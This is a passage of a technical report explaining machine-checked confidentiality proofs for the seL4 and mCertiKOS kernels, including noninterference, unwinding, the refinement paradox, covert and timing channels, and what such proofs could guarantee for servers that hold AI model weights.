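# Machine-checked confidentiality proofs for kernels, hypervisors and enclaves, and what they could prove about servers that hold AI model weights

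## What a confidentiality proof claims and what a weight server is

An operating system's kernel controls a computer's memory and devices and isolates programs from one another. A hypervisor isolates whole virtual machines from one another, and an enclave monitor isolates small protected programs even from the operating system. A confidentiality proof is a mathematical argument that software of this kind never lets one program's data reach another program that has no right to it. Since 2013 researchers have completed such proofs, with a computer checking every step, for the seL4 microkernel, the mCertiKOS kernel, the Komodo enclave monitor, several systems verified with a tool called Nickel, the SeKVM hypervisor and Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine.

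Companies that build frontier AI models would have a use for a proof that a machine holding a model's weights does not leak them through its system software. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Existing proofs cover much smaller systems. The seL4 proof, which Murray, Matichuk and colleagues describe in *seL4*, covers a kernel of 8,830 lines of C on ARM machines with a single processor. A machine that serves a frontier model runs far more code on far more complicated hardware.

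A weight server is a machine that holds a model's weights unencrypted in CPU and GPU memory in order to answer queries. The host CPU runs the operating system and the inference program, which passes each query to the model and assembles the answer. The GPUs keep the weights in their own memory and do nearly all the arithmetic. A network card receives queries and sends answers. Operators log in to install updates, read logs and restart anything that has crashed. All of these need some access to do their jobs, and a flaw in the software between them can let one with limited access obtain a copy of the weights.

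Software flaws matter more when the thief may be a state. An intelligence service can pay specialists for months to find one flaw that others have missed, and it needs to use that flaw only once, because nobody can recall a copied file. Testing finds the flaws that testers think to look for, but a proof can exclude a whole class of flaws, including those nobody has thought of. In 2013, Murray and colleagues described mainstream operating systems as "riddled with security problems" and pointed to critical vulnerabilities in hypervisors such as Xen. A proof can address the kind of attacker in their threat model, where every program outside the kernel is malicious, the programs work together, and the attacker knows all the code on the machine. The model also assumes that the hardware is trustworthy and the machine is in a secure room, so it excludes physical tampering by, for example, a bribed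 technician.

### Specifications and refinement

A specification is a precise description, written in formal logic, of what a program may do. For example, a memory allocator might manage a pool of 10 pages, which are fixed-size blocks of memory. Its specification might require it to hand over some free page on request and return the page's number, or return an error if no page is free. The C code has to determine which free page to hand over, perhaps by always picking the lowest-numbered one.

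The code refines the specification if the specification allows every behaviour of the code. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels*, write this as a subset relation. Let $exec(A, s, \alpha)$ be the set of states that system $A$ can reach from state $s$ by performing the sequence of actions $\alpha$. Then $C$ refines $A$ when

$exec(C, s, \alpha) \subseteq exec(A, s, \alpha)$ for every $s$ and $\alpha$.

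In a machine-checked proof, people write the argument in a formal language and a program verifies each inference. The seL4 team used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a small core program checks every derivation, so only a defect in that core could let a false step through. Sigurbjarnarson, Nelson and colleagues instead used Z3 in *Nickel*. Z3 is an SMT solver, a program that automatically decides whether any assignment of values satisfies a logical formula.

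Refinement saves labour because the team can reason about the short specification and carry the result down to the code. For seL4, Murray and colleagues estimate that this reduces the work by about a factor of ten. But a refinement proof doesn't establish confidentiality by itself. If the specification contains a call that returns another program's memory, correct code will return that memory too, so a confidentiality proof also needs a definition of what counts as a leak.

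The older definitions listed who may read and write which file. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, argues that these describe a mechanism and give no guidance where the mechanism falls short. His example is the Bell and La Padula model, the most influential of these definitions. It constrains the flow of information through the objects it recognises, but it does not count the access tables as objects, so two of the operations in its best-known application leak information. A kernel has much internal bookkeeping like this, shared by all the programs on the machine.

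### Noninterference

In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined one group of users as not interfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. For any sequence of commands, the second group must get the same output when the first group's commands are deleted. The definition doesn't refer to files, tables or permissions, so it applies to a leak through any of them.

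Later papers use the term "domain" where Goguen and Meseguer used "user". A domain is one of the parties that a system is proved to keep apart, such as a process, a virtual machine or an enclave. Some papers call it a partition or a principal.

For weights, a variant that von Oheimb introduced in *Information Flow Control Revisited* fits better. He called it nonleakage. Run the server twice, with the same queries and the same operator commands, but with different weights in memory. If some domain observes the same thing in both runs, whatever the two sets of weights, then it has learned nothing about them. In symbols, where states $s$ and $t$ differ only in the secret, the requirement for an observing domain $u$ is

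$output(u, run(\alpha, s)) = output(u, run(\alpha, t))$ for every sequence $\alpha$.

Goguen and Meseguer's deletion test also hides whether the secret program did anything at all. A weight server has little need of that. Everyone knows that it is running a model, and the secret is the numbers. (The seL4 theorem is a descendant of von Oheimb's variant too.)

Two programs now share the earlier pool of 10 pages. The secret program allocates $w$ pages, where $w$ depends on its secret. The other program, the observer, makes a system call that returns the number of free pages. The call returns 10 when $w = 0$ and 9 when $w = 1$. Noninterference fails because the two runs differ only in the secret, yet the observer sees different numbers. It fails even though neither program has read the other's memory and the hardware's memory protection has worked correctly.

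This leak would be trivial if the secret program were honest. But if a thief has planted code in the inference program, that code can transmit three bits per round by holding between 0 and 7 pages at a time. At a million rounds a second, the two programs could transfer a one-terabyte file of weights in about a month.

Fixed quotas fix the example. If each program has five pages of its own and the call returns only the number left of the caller's five, the result no longer depends on $w$. Removing the call but keeping the shared pool would not have been enough, because the observer could allocate pages until it got an error and count them. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues list error codes among the covert channels, a term they take from Lampson's 1973 work for channels that nobody intended to carry information. They stress that such channels are often inherent in an interface's design, so even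 a flawless implementation leaks. Fixed quotas also mean that one program can run out of memory while the other's pages lie idle.

### Unwinding

Noninterference makes a claim about every possible sequence of actions, and there are infinitely many. An unwinding theorem reduces the claim to conditions on single steps. In Rushby's version the person doing the proof first chooses, for each domain $u$, a relation that holds between two states when everything $u$ can observe is the same in both. Such states are indistinguishable to $u$. Noninterference then follows from three conditions:

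- Output consistency: an action by $u$ returns the same output in any two states that are indistinguishable to $u$.
- Step consistency: if two states are indistinguishable to $u$, they stay so after the same action in each.
- Local respect: if the policy forbids domain $v$ to influence $u$, an action by $v$ leaves the state indistinguishable, to $u$, from what it was.

The proof is by induction on the length of the sequence. It compares the full run with the run that omits the forbidden actions. Step consistency keeps their states indistinguishable when both runs take a step, and local respect does so when only the full run takes one. Output consistency then guarantees that the indistinguishable final states produce equal outputs.

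No relation satisfies all three conditions for the shared pool. If the observer's relation ignores the count of free pages, output consistency fails because two "indistinguishable" states return 10 and 9. If the relation includes the count, local respect fails because the secret program's allocation changes it. Rushby also proved that every secure system has some relation that satisfies all three conditions, so the shared pool is insecure. With quotas, a relation that covers the observer's own pages and its own count satisfies all three. In practice, a failed condition is useful to engineers because it identifies a particular operation and piece of state.

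### Permitted routes

A weight server violates plain noninterference as soon as it answers a query. The answers depend on the weights, so two runs with different weights send different text to the network. The designer wants the weights to influence the network only through one program, the release component, which is allowed to pass on data derived from them. Computer scientists call such deliberate release declassification.

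Rushby worked through the same problem on an encryption device. Messages arrive in plaintext on a side he calls Red and leave on a side called Black. The body of each message goes through an encryption unit, while the header goes around it through a bypass because network switches have to read it. Everything Black receives originates in Red, so the policy can't forbid all influence from Red to Black. It also has to stop Red from sending plaintext straight across, so it allows influence only through the encryption unit and the bypass. Such a policy is intransitive, meaning that A may influence B and B may influence C, but A may not influence C directly.

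Goguen and Meseguer had proposed policies like this, but the original definition gives them no sensible meaning. Rushby shows that if A must have no observable effect on C, B can satisfy the policy only by splitting into two halves that never communicate, one receiving from A and one sending to C. An encryption device built that way could not deliver any of the messages it encrypted.

The repair, which Rushby credits to Haigh and Young, deletes an action by A from the comparison only if no later action by B could have carried its effects to C. Suppose the inference program computes one answer, the release component sends it, and the inference program starts on a second answer. The network's observations may depend on the first computation but must not depend on the second, because the release component has not acted since the second began. Von Oheimb's two-run version achieves the same result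 by requiring the two starting states to agree on every domain that had a permitted route to the observer during the run.

This is intransitive noninterference, which restricts the route information can take but not what information is sent along it. Rushby says in a footnote that specifying what the encryption unit and the bypass must do is a separate problem. That problem is large for a weight server, because a release component that sent out the weights themselves would satisfy the policy.

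### Time and devices

The count of free pages is a storage channel, which leaks information through a stored value. Registers, memory contents, identifiers and error codes can leak information the same way. A timing channel leaks information through how long something takes. For example, two programs on one processor usually share a cache, a small fast memory for recently used data. If the secret program fills the cache when its secret bit is 1 and leaves it alone when the bit is 0, the other program can recover the bit by timing its own reads, even with page quotas in place.

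Most noninterference proofs don't rule out timing channels, because a theorem covers only the observations included in its model of the machine, and the usual models leave out the hardware's fine-grained timing. In the seL4 paper, Murray and colleagues argue that nobody can completely prevent timing channels on modern commodity hardware. They say the realistic aim is to reduce how much information these channels carry, for instance by emptying the cache whenever the processor switches programs, or by dividing up the cache. Each remedy reduces performance.

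Their size gives weights some protection against slow leaks that other secrets lack. A channel of 256 bits per second leaks a typical encryption key in one second but would take roughly a thousand years to leak a terabyte of weights. This protection disappears if an encrypted copy of the weights exists somewhere and the key is on the machine.

The processor checks every memory access that a program makes, but a network card or GPU can use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write main memory without going through the CPU. A malicious or misprogrammed device can therefore copy another domain's pages even when the kernel behaves correctly. An IOMMU, which Arm calls an SMMU, is hardware between devices and memory that limits which addresses each device can reach. The 2013 seL4 proof assumes that DMA is off, though the paper suggests that IOMMUs might allow this assumption to be relaxed later.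 A weight server can hardly switch DMA off, since weights are normally loaded into GPU memory that way.

### The refinement paradox

Under the ordinary definitions, code that refines a secure specification is not necessarily secure. The plan to save labour by proving the specification secure, and then proving that the code refines it, therefore does not establish that the code is secure.

The standard counterexample starts from the specification "print 0 or 1", which leaves the choice open. A program that prints a random bit meets this specification and is secure, because its output is unrelated to any secret. A program that prints a secret bit $h$ has $\{h\}$ as its set of possible outputs. This is a subset of $\{0, 1\}$, so by the definition above the program refines the specification, even though it reveals the secret. Morgan puts the paradox in terms of the secret itself, noting that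 replacing a secret that can have two values by one that can have only one value is, classically, a refinement. Specialists are still working on the problem. Kammüller (2024), in *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II*, calls refining information-flow security an old and difficult task and generalises a solution of Morgan's.

The allocator has this flaw. Its specification requires it to return "some free page", and the code returns the lowest-numbered one, which is a valid refinement. But if the secret program has already taken pages 0 to $w-1$ of the shared pool, the next caller receives page number $w$. The word "some" allows the code's choice of page to depend on the secret.

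Murray and colleagues, in their paper on noninterference for kernels, avoid the paradox by strengthening the property. Their unwinding conditions imply that, from any given state, all possible outcomes of an action must look the same to every domain. The specification may still leave choices open, as long as no domain can see which option was taken. "Print 0 or 1" fails this test, and so does "hand over some free page". They could then prove that the property survives refinement, because the code's possible steps are a subset of the specification's, and a condition that holds for all pairs of steps in a set also holds in a subset. However, people have to make the specification more definite wherever a choice is visible. For seL4 this took about 23 person-months, nearly as long as the 26 or so spent on the information-flow proof itself.

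### How a proved system can still leak

Attackers have broken systems with published security proofs. The seL4 paper gives three causes: the proof is wrong, its assumptions are unrealistic, or the property it proves is weaker than people thought.

Paper proofs run a real risk of being wrong, and this has happened with noninterference. Rushby reports that Goguen and Meseguer's first treatment of permitted routes was incorrect, as they recognised themselves, and that the unwinding theorem Haigh and Young then published was also incorrect. Rushby checked his own proof by machine. Machine checking makes the risk very small, and Murray and colleagues regard it as a non-issue in practice because anyone who distrusts Isabelle can export the complete proof and run it through several independently written checkers.

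Assumptions deserve much more suspicion, because the computer that checks the proof takes them as given. The seL4 proof assumes a correct compiler, correct hardware, correct assembly and boot code, and a correct initial configuration. These and the kernel belong to the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software whose failure could break the security claim. An assumption can also cover most of what the proof was meant to establish. When von Oheimb applied his method to the Infineon SLE66, a smart-card processor, he could not prove that the chip's own functions kept secret data inside, because the model left those functions largely unspecified. He had to add that property as an axiom.

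The third cause is the hardest for an outsider to spot, because nothing in the proof is false. Many tools check a version of noninterference that ignores whether a program finishes, and people often put the resulting leak at one bit. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues showed that a program that produces output as it runs can leak more. For example, a program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on, and hangs when it reaches the secret number, reveals the whole number. seL4 does not have this problem, because a separate proof establishes that its kernel calls always finish. Van der Meyden argues that the definitions of intransitive noninterference based on deleting actions are also too weak for certain policies, and he has proposed stronger ones.

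An earlier machine-checked analysis of the SLE66 chip counted a secret as leaked only if its exact representation appeared on the chip's external interface, so it did not cover partial or indirect leaks. A weight server that sent out its weights with every bit inverted would pass that test.

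## The seL4 microkernel

seL4 is a microkernel, an operating-system kernel cut down to the functions that need full control of the hardware. It manages threads, memory protection, interrupts and messages between programs. File systems, network software and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. Researchers at NICTA, an Australian research institute, proved in 2009 that seL4's C code refines a specification of its behaviour. In 2011 they proved integrity, which means roughly that a program can change only what it has authority to change. The confidentiality proof that Murray and colleagues published in 2013 uses both results.

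Other teams had proved noninterference for kernels, but only for hand-written models of the code. For INTEGRITY-178B, a commercial real-time operating system, only a careful informal argument connects the model to the program that runs, so a coding mistake could make the system leak even if the proof is correct. The seL4 theorem applies to the C code itself, and Murray and colleagues believed it was the first such theorem for a general-purpose kernel.

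### Capabilities

A program on seL4 needs a capability for every operation it requests from the kernel. A capability is a reference to one kernel object, such as a thread or a page of memory, with a set of rights over it. For example, a thread can stop another thread or read its registers only if it holds a capability to that other thread. Programs can't forge capabilities, because the kernel stores them in its own tables. A program refers to a capability by its position in a table, and the kernel rejects the call if that position is empty.

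Capabilities also let seL4 do without the shared pool of pages that leaked information in the earlier allocator example. When the machine starts, the kernel hands capabilities for all the free memory to an initial program, which divides the memory among the domains. A domain that wants a new thread or page table has to supply the memory for it from its own share. One domain's allocations therefore can't use up another's memory, and there is no common count of free pages to read. The kernel itself can't run out of memory either, as Gernot Heiser (2026), one of seL4's creators, points out in *Operating Systems With the Reliability of Mathematics*.

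The initial program also sets up the communication channels between domains and then destroys itself. The confidentiality theorem applies from then on. A program can still create threads, send messages and free memory inside its own domain, and a domain can hold a modified Linux system with all its applications.

Two kinds of channel can carry information between domains in one direction only. The first is a page of memory that one domain can write and the other can only read. The second is an asynchronous endpoint, a kernel object through which a sender sends a notification without waiting for a receiver.

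### From access rights to permitted flows

A noninterference theorem needs a policy specifying which domains may influence which others. For seL4, Murray and colleagues defined rules for computing this policy from the capabilities the initial program has handed out, so nobody writes it by hand.

The starting point is an access control policy, which assigns every kernel object and memory location to a domain. It also lists the authority each domain has over each of the others, such as reading, writing, sending and receiving messages, resetting an object, or complete control. The list must include everything the actual capabilities permit, and it must not let any domain grant capabilities to another, because a domain could then acquire rights that the list leaves out. The 2011 integrity work had proved that under these conditions no domain's authority grows beyond the list.

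The next step is to work out each domain's extent, the set of domains it can learn about directly. This set includes the domain itself, any domain whose memory it can read, and any domain whose data the kernel consults during a system call and then reveals in the result. The information-flow policy lets domain $v$ influence domain $u$, written $v \leadsto u$, if $v$ has the authority to change anything in $u$'s extent.

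The paper's example has two domains. Domain 2 can read one page of domain 1's memory, and domain 1 can send notifications to an endpoint in domain 2. Domain 1's extent is only itself, while domain 2's extent includes both domains. Domain 1 can change its own memory, which lies in domain 2's extent, so the policy allows information to flow from domain 1 to domain 2. Domain 2 has no authority to change anything in domain 1, so the policy forbids any flow back.

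The scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which domain runs next, counts as a domain itself. It has to influence every other domain, since a domain can detect when it is running. The rules forbid other domains from influencing the scheduler, because information could then flow through it from any domain to any other. Murray and colleagues had to replace seL4's original scheduler to meet this requirement. The new one runs the domains in a fixed, repeating order and gives each a fixed amount of time. If a domain has nothing to do, the processor idles until its time is up.

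### The theorem

The theorem follows von Oheimb's nonleakage, in which two runs start from states that differ only in the secret. Here, states $s$ and $t$ are indistinguishable to domain $u$, written $s \sim_u t$, when everything in $u$'s extent is the same in both. The domain running in state $s$ is written $active(s)$.

Since the policy has permitted routes, the definition needs to know which domains had a route to $u$ during a run of $n$ steps from $s$. A recursive function computes this set. For a run of no steps,

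$sources(0, s, u) = \{u\}$.

For a run of $n+1$ steps, let $s'$ range over the states that can follow $s$. Then

$sources(n+1, s, u) = \bigcap_{s'} sources(n, s', u) \,\cup\, R(s)$,

where $R(s) = \{active(s)\}$ if, for every $s'$, the running domain may influence some member of $sources(n, s', u)$, and $R(s)$ is empty otherwise. In words, a domain counts as a source if it still has a route to $u$ after the first step whatever happens in that step. The domain that takes the first step also counts if it may pass information to some domain that has a route from there.

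Nonleakage requires the following for every number of steps $n$, every domain $u$, and all states $s$ and $t$ that the system can actually reach. If $s$ and $t$ are indistinguishable to the scheduler and to every domain in $sources(n, s, u)$, then

$s' \sim_u t'$ for all states $s'$ and $t'$ that $n$ steps from $s$ and $t$ can produce.

Suppose a weight server has a domain W that runs the model, a domain R for the release component and a domain N for the network software. W may influence R, and R may influence N, but W may not influence N directly. Suppose they take one turn each in the order R, W, N. The sources for N are easiest to compute backwards, starting from the set {N}. N's turn adds nothing, and neither does W's, because W may not influence N directly. R may influence N, so R's turn makes the set {R, N}. The theorem then guarantees that N's final state is the same whatever weights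 W held at the start. In the order W, R, N, the set is {W, R, N}, because W may influence R and R's turn comes later. The two starting states must then agree on W's contents too, so the theorem puts no limit on what N learns about the weights.

R always runs again on a repeating schedule, so the kernel theorem would guarantee only that the weights can't reach N except through R.

### Why nonleakage

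Goguen and Meseguer's definition and its descendants also require that a domain not learn whether another domain has acted. Murray and colleagues argue that this makes little sense for seL4, because the schedule is fixed and every domain may know it. When a domain gets its turn, it can work out how many turns each of the others has had. Murray and colleagues' definition therefore allows a domain to know that number but not to learn anything about what the others did in their turns.

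Older definitions also assume that an action identifies the domain that performed it. In a kernel, any domain can make the same system call, and the kernel checks the scheduler's records to find out which domain is running. Murray and colleagues' paper on noninterference for kernels therefore makes the link between actions and domains depend on the current state. As a result, the proof has to cover scheduling decisions. For example, it would fail for a scheduler that ran one domain sooner because another was idle.

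Time caused another difficulty. The model has no clock, but it counts the kernel's checks for interrupts. During long system calls, the kernel stops at intervals to check, and the number of checks depends on the data the call is working on. If another domain could see the count after every step, it would learn something about that data. Murray and colleagues therefore merged everything a domain does between two timer ticks into a single step, so that the count at the end of the step always stands at the next tick, whatever the domain did.

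They justify the merging by noting that no other domain can look at the count until it next runs, which is after the tick. This is true on a single core, but on a multicore machine another domain may be running at the same moment, so the argument wouldn't apply without changes.

### Checking single steps

For seL4, a single unwinding condition is enough, and it is equivalent to nonleakage. The condition applies to any domain $u$ and any two reachable states $s$ and $t$ that are indistinguishable to $u$, to the scheduler and, if the running domain may influence $u$, to the running domain as well. It requires that whenever one step can lead from $s$ to $s'$ and from $t$ to $t'$, the states $s'$ and $t'$ are indistinguishable to $u$.

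The work this requires depends on which domain is running and which is observing. When the running domain may not influence $u$, its step must leave $u$ unchanged, which the team could prove using the 2011 integrity theorem. When $u$ is the scheduler, the merged steps make the condition easy to prove.

Most of the work was in the remaining situation, where the running domain may influence $u$. Here the team had to show that the kernel reveals only data it has permission to reveal. For each function in the specification, they proved that two runs starting from states that agree on the permitted data return the same value and end in states that still agree. Two functions that have this property also have it when run in sequence, so an existing automatic tool could assemble most of the proof. In 2012 Murray and colleagues reported covering 98% of the functions in under 15 person-months.

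The tool couldn't handle functions that legitimately read secret data but must not reveal it. The main example is sending a notification. The kernel must check whether a thread is waiting at the endpoint, which is information about another domain, so two runs can take different paths through the code. The team had to prove by hand, for every possible state of the endpoint, that the sender gets the same result. Murray and colleagues describe these proofs as among the most challenging of the project.

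Switching between domains also required a separate proof. On ARM, seL4 keeps one page of memory that all threads share and writes information about the running thread there. Domains take turns using this page and the processor's registers. The team proved that neither contains anything from the previous domain after a switch.

This reasoning is all about the specification, which is 4,970 lines of Isabelle. The 2009 proof showed that the C code refines the specification, and refinement preserves the team's form of nonleakage, so the theorem also holds for the C code without a second proof. The team first had to repair the 2009 proof because they had changed the scheduler and parts of the specification.

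### The channels the team found

The proof work revealed several channels, some of which surprised people who had worked with seL4 for years. The team changed the kernel's behavior to close only one of them, the scheduler, which developers already knew did not isolate domains.

Deleting objects created a channel between domains that nobody had explicitly considered. seL4 destroys an object when somebody deletes the last capability to it. If two domains hold capabilities to the same endpoint and one deletes its copy, the kernel destroys the endpoint only if the other domain no longer has a copy. A domain can therefore send a bit by keeping or deleting its own. The team closed the channel by restricting how people may set the system up, without changing the code. The initial program has to create an extra capability table that no domain can reach, and put in it a copy of every capability that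 crosses between domains, so that no domain can ever delete the last copy. This makes communication channels between domains permanent, so an operator would have to restart the machine to add or remove one.

Interrupts were another channel, because the kernel doesn't isolate one domain's interrupts from another's. The team again added a restriction instead of rewriting the kernel. The initial program must not give any domain the right to receive interrupts, and only the timer interrupt, which the kernel uses for scheduling, may be on. Device drivers therefore have to check their devices repeatedly. This is common in separation kernels, but a weight server's network and GPU drivers would have to do it too.

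The team expected trouble from synchronous messages, where the sender waits until the receiver is ready. The sender learns something about the receiver from the wait, so information flows both ways. The rules that compute the policy treat such a connection as a two-way flow, so a designer who wants a one-way channel can't use it. The team still had to prove that synchronous messages leak nothing to anyone else.

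The remaining channels were also cases of the "some free page" problem. In several places the C code used its internal data to make a choice that programs could see, while the specification allowed any choice. The team rewrote the specification to describe how the code chooses, then proved that the choice is harmless. The specification could still leave open how the kernel numbers address spaces internally, because no program sees the result.

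The theorem does not cover storage that the kernel never accesses and the model leaves out. Murray and colleagues give the example of a new processor with extra registers. If developers port seL4 to it and forget to clear those registers when switching domains, programs could use them to pass data, and the proof might still succeed.

### Effort

The project took 21 months and about 51 person-months of work. Only about two person-months went into the new scheduler. Nearly half the work went into making the specification definite enough, even though the functions that still needed this in 2012 made up only about 2% of the total. The finished proof has 27,756 lines, about three for every line of C.

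These figures exclude the earlier proofs. Murray and colleagues put the functional correctness proof at about 25 person-years and the integrity proof at 10 person-months. They estimate that proving confidentiality directly about the C code would have taken more than 25 person-years. Heiser gives 11 person-years for functional correctness, but he excludes the reusable tools the team built. The 51 person-months therefore cover the work of adding confidentiality to a kernel that already had a complete correctness proof, which very few systems have. Heiser says that verification effort grows with the square of the size of the specification, which suggests that a kernel ten times as large could take about a hundred times the work.

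### Assumptions in 2013 and now

Some of the assumptions are conditions stated in the theorem, which whoever sets up the system must meet. The capabilities must match the access control policy, only the timer interrupt may be enabled, and the unreachable copies of cross-domain capabilities must exist. The team considered these easy to ensure with careful initialisation. The project has since developed a program that sets up a system from a written description and provably follows it. This verified setup is available only in some configurations, according to *seL4 Proofs*, a page by the seL4 Foundation, which oversees the kernel's development. The page also states that confidentiality holds between the scheduler's domains and not between arbitrary threads. Two programs whose data must be kept secret from each other therefore need separate slots in the fixed schedule.

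The proof also assumes that some parts of the machine are correct. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these assumptions as they stand today, and most have changed little since 2013.

| Assumption about | In the 2013 paper | On the current page |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler and linker | Correct | Checked by a separate proof on some architectures |
| Assembly code | 450 lines, correct | About 340 lines on Arm, correct |
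| Boot code | Correct | About 1,200 lines, correct |
| Hardware | Matches the model | Matches the model, and nobody has tampered with it |
| DMA | Off | Absent, or the devices do not misbehave |
| Timing | Outside the model | Outside the model |

The one real improvement is that the compiler is no longer part of the trusted computing base. The project's tools now compare the machine code that the compiler produced with the meaning that the C proof gave to the source code. If they match, a compiler bug can't have changed the kernel's behaviour. Heiser notes that this matters because the compiler, GCC, has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and probably contains bugs. The check uses several tools, including Z3, and the Foundation says that some of them offer less assurance than Isabelle.

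The seL4 Foundation's current wording on DMA is a little more permissive than the 2013 wording, because it allows devices that use DMA if they do not misbehave. However, the Foundation says the proof carries over only if the drivers for such devices are formally verified, which on a weight server would include the GPU driver. An older version of the page, from Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4, mentioned work to remove the DMA assumption with Arm's SMMU, but the current page does not. Systems built on seL4 do use IOMMUs to confine devices, but the proof still relies on the assumption.

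The page also describes a weak point in the treatment of virtual memory. The kernel accesses memory through the same address tables it manages, so a mistake in them could change what it reads. The team proved a set of conditions that prevent this, but they worked out by hand which conditions to prove, and Isabelle would not detect a missing one.

An attacker may be able to break the hardware assumption without physical access to the machine. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same memory rows so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, which may belong to someone else. Heiser lists Rowhammer among the events that void the proof's guarantees.

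seL4's defect record suggests that problems are more likely to be found in what the proof assumes than in the code it verifies. The seL4 Foundation says that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. It also says that people have found small defects since then in every class of code or behaviour that the proof takes for granted, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. Both claims come from the project itself, but the code is public and the second claim does not favour the project. In the second half of 2026, the project audited the parts of the kernel outside the proofs and released version 17.0.0 with the fixes, some of them relevant to security. *seL4 News* credits Anthropic with reporting some of the problems.

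### 64-bit Arm and multiple cores

A proof about seL4 holds only for particular processors and settings, because part of the code differs between them. The 2013 theorem covered 32-bit ARM chips, which were soon out of date. In *seL4 integrity enforcement proved for RISC-V* (microkerneldude, 2021), one of the original developers complained that seL4 had "an unparalleled verification story for an obsolescent version of the architecture". That year the project finished the integrity proof for RISC-V, an open processor design. The seL4 Foundation announced the confidentiality proof a few months later in *Proof that seL4 enforces confidentiality established for RISC-V*.

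The confidentiality proof for seL4 on 64-bit Arm (AArch64), the design used in many current servers, was almost certainly complete by the end of August 2026. Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, had reported at the seL4 Summit (2024) that the functional correctness proof was complete. In March 2026 Heiser expected the confidentiality proof by the middle of the year. The seL4 Foundation's announcement, *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*, is undated, but the foundation's news page places it after an item for 29 July 2026, and Barry (2026), of Proofcraft, described the result as recent for a talk on 2 September.

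The 64-bit proof had to cover two kinds of object that were new to the confidentiality work. One is the virtual processor that seL4 provides when it acts as a hypervisor and runs a whole operating system as a guest. The other is the state of the floating-point unit, which does arithmetic on fractional numbers. Both are stored partly in physical registers, and Barry explains that their contents may stay there when the kernel switches programs. The 2013 paper contains a warning about this kind of leftover register data, and the Proofcraft team needed new proof techniques to deal with it. The result is useful for a weight server because the inference program would almost certainly need a full operating system such as Linux.

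For a server, the largest gap in the verification is multicore execution. Heiser states that the verification applies only to a single-core configuration, and server processors have dozens of cores. A multicore version of seL4 exists, but it is unverified, and the Foundation lists it among the configurations in which people have found defects. The verification in progress is for a multikernel, in which each core runs its own copy of the kernel. This design avoids the hardest part of multicore proofs, reasoning about two cores changing the same kernel data at once.

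A weight server would also need a proof about its release component, which runs above the kernel, and that proof has to rely on facts about what each system call does. Sison, in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, explains that these facts are mostly unproved. The existing proofs show that the code matches the specification, but nobody has fully proved that the specification does what the English reference manual describes. Calls that wait for another program are especially hard to verify. A program that waits for a notification enters the kernel once, any number of unrelated events follow, and another program's call finally wakes it. The proof has to combine these events into one statement about the original call. Sison reports that the proofs for a few such cases are nearly complete.

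### Time protection

The confidentiality theorem barely covers timing. Murray and colleagues name two timing channels that certainly existed in seL4 in 2013. One is the shared cache. The other arises because the kernel doesn't respond to the timer while handling a system call, so a domain can make a call just before its time is up and delay the start of the next domain's turn by an amount it controls.

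Researchers at Trustworthy Systems, now part of UNSW Sydney, have been working on a general remedy that they call time protection. By analogy with memory protection, the kernel isolates the hardware state that affects how fast programs run. Sison explains the principle, from work by Qian Ge and colleagues, that every piece of this state must be either divided between domains or reset to a fixed condition whenever the kernel switches domains.

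Cache colouring can divide the large caches outside a core between domains. On seL4, the initial program hands out the physical pages, and it gives each domain pages that map to a different part of the cache. The small caches and prediction buffers inside a core can't be divided this way, so the kernel has to empty them at each switch between domains. Emptying a cache takes longer when it holds more modified data, so the kernel must wait until a fixed time, long enough for the slowest possible switch, before it starts the next domain.

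Ge's team built time protection into seL4 on x86 and Arm processors, and their measurements showed that it worked where the hardware gave enough support. But every processor they tested lacked instructions to clear some of its internal state, and sometimes the feature that held the state couldn't be turned off either. No change to the kernel can close the timing channels that this leaves. UNSW and ETH Zürich have since worked together on a RISC-V design that has the missing features. One instruction clears everything inside the core and waits until a set time, and the kernel can divide the large cache flexibly and clear one part at a time. The design shows that chip makers could support time protection, but a weight server built from the x86 and Arm chips that Ge's team tested would still have those timing channels.

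The proof of time protection is unfinished. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes its state as of June 2026. The main obstacle is that the kernel uses the cache. If it reads another domain's memory while handling a system call, that read can change how fast the other domain runs later, even if the kernel never reveals the data. The proof therefore has to show that the kernel only accesses addresses that belong to the running domain.

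In 2024 the team planned to have the specification record every address the kernel touches and check it against the policy. This change broke more than 685 existing proofs, beyond those the team had already repaired. The C code also touches addresses that have no counterpart in the specification, so ordinary refinement would not have carried the result over to it. The team now fixes a set of permitted addresses in advance and proves that the kernel's references never point outside it. In June 2026 they were still proving this for the specification and had yet to extend the proof to the C code, which was the next task.

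Even when finished, this first proof will cover only domains that never communicate. A weight server needs at least a channel from the model to the release component, and Sison shows how a permitted one-way channel can leak information backwards through timing. Suppose domain S writes to a shared page that domain T can only read. When T reads the page, it changes which parts of the page are in the cache. S can time its accesses to the page to tell which parts T has read.

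Varun Sethu, a student in the group, tried several ways to prevent this on ordinary hardware. Copying the data between separate pages was slow, and reserving part of the cache for shared pages wasted space. Loading other data into the cache to push the shared page out still leaked. The group is now building such channels on the new RISC-V hardware, where the kernel can clear only the part of the cache that holds the shared page. It plans to do the proof for them later, as a separate step.

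## The mCertiKOS kernel

The seL4 proof assumes that the kernel's assembly code is correct. That code saves one program's registers and loads another's, so a mistake in it can leak data directly. In *End-to-End Verification of Information-Flow Security for C and Assembly Programs*, Costanzo, Shao and Gu (2016) proved confidentiality for the mCertiKOS kernel, including its assembly code.

The kernel is a version of mCertiKOS, which researchers at Yale University built for x86 processors. It has about 3,000 lines of C and 354 lines of assembly, and it runs on a single core. It offers only nine operations, two of which are ordinary memory reads and writes. A process can also create a child process, check how many more pages of memory it may allocate, print output, or yield the processor. Each process is a separate domain, and the theorem rules out any flow of information between domains. The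 team wrote the proof in Coq, a proof assistant comparable to Isabelle.

### Observation functions

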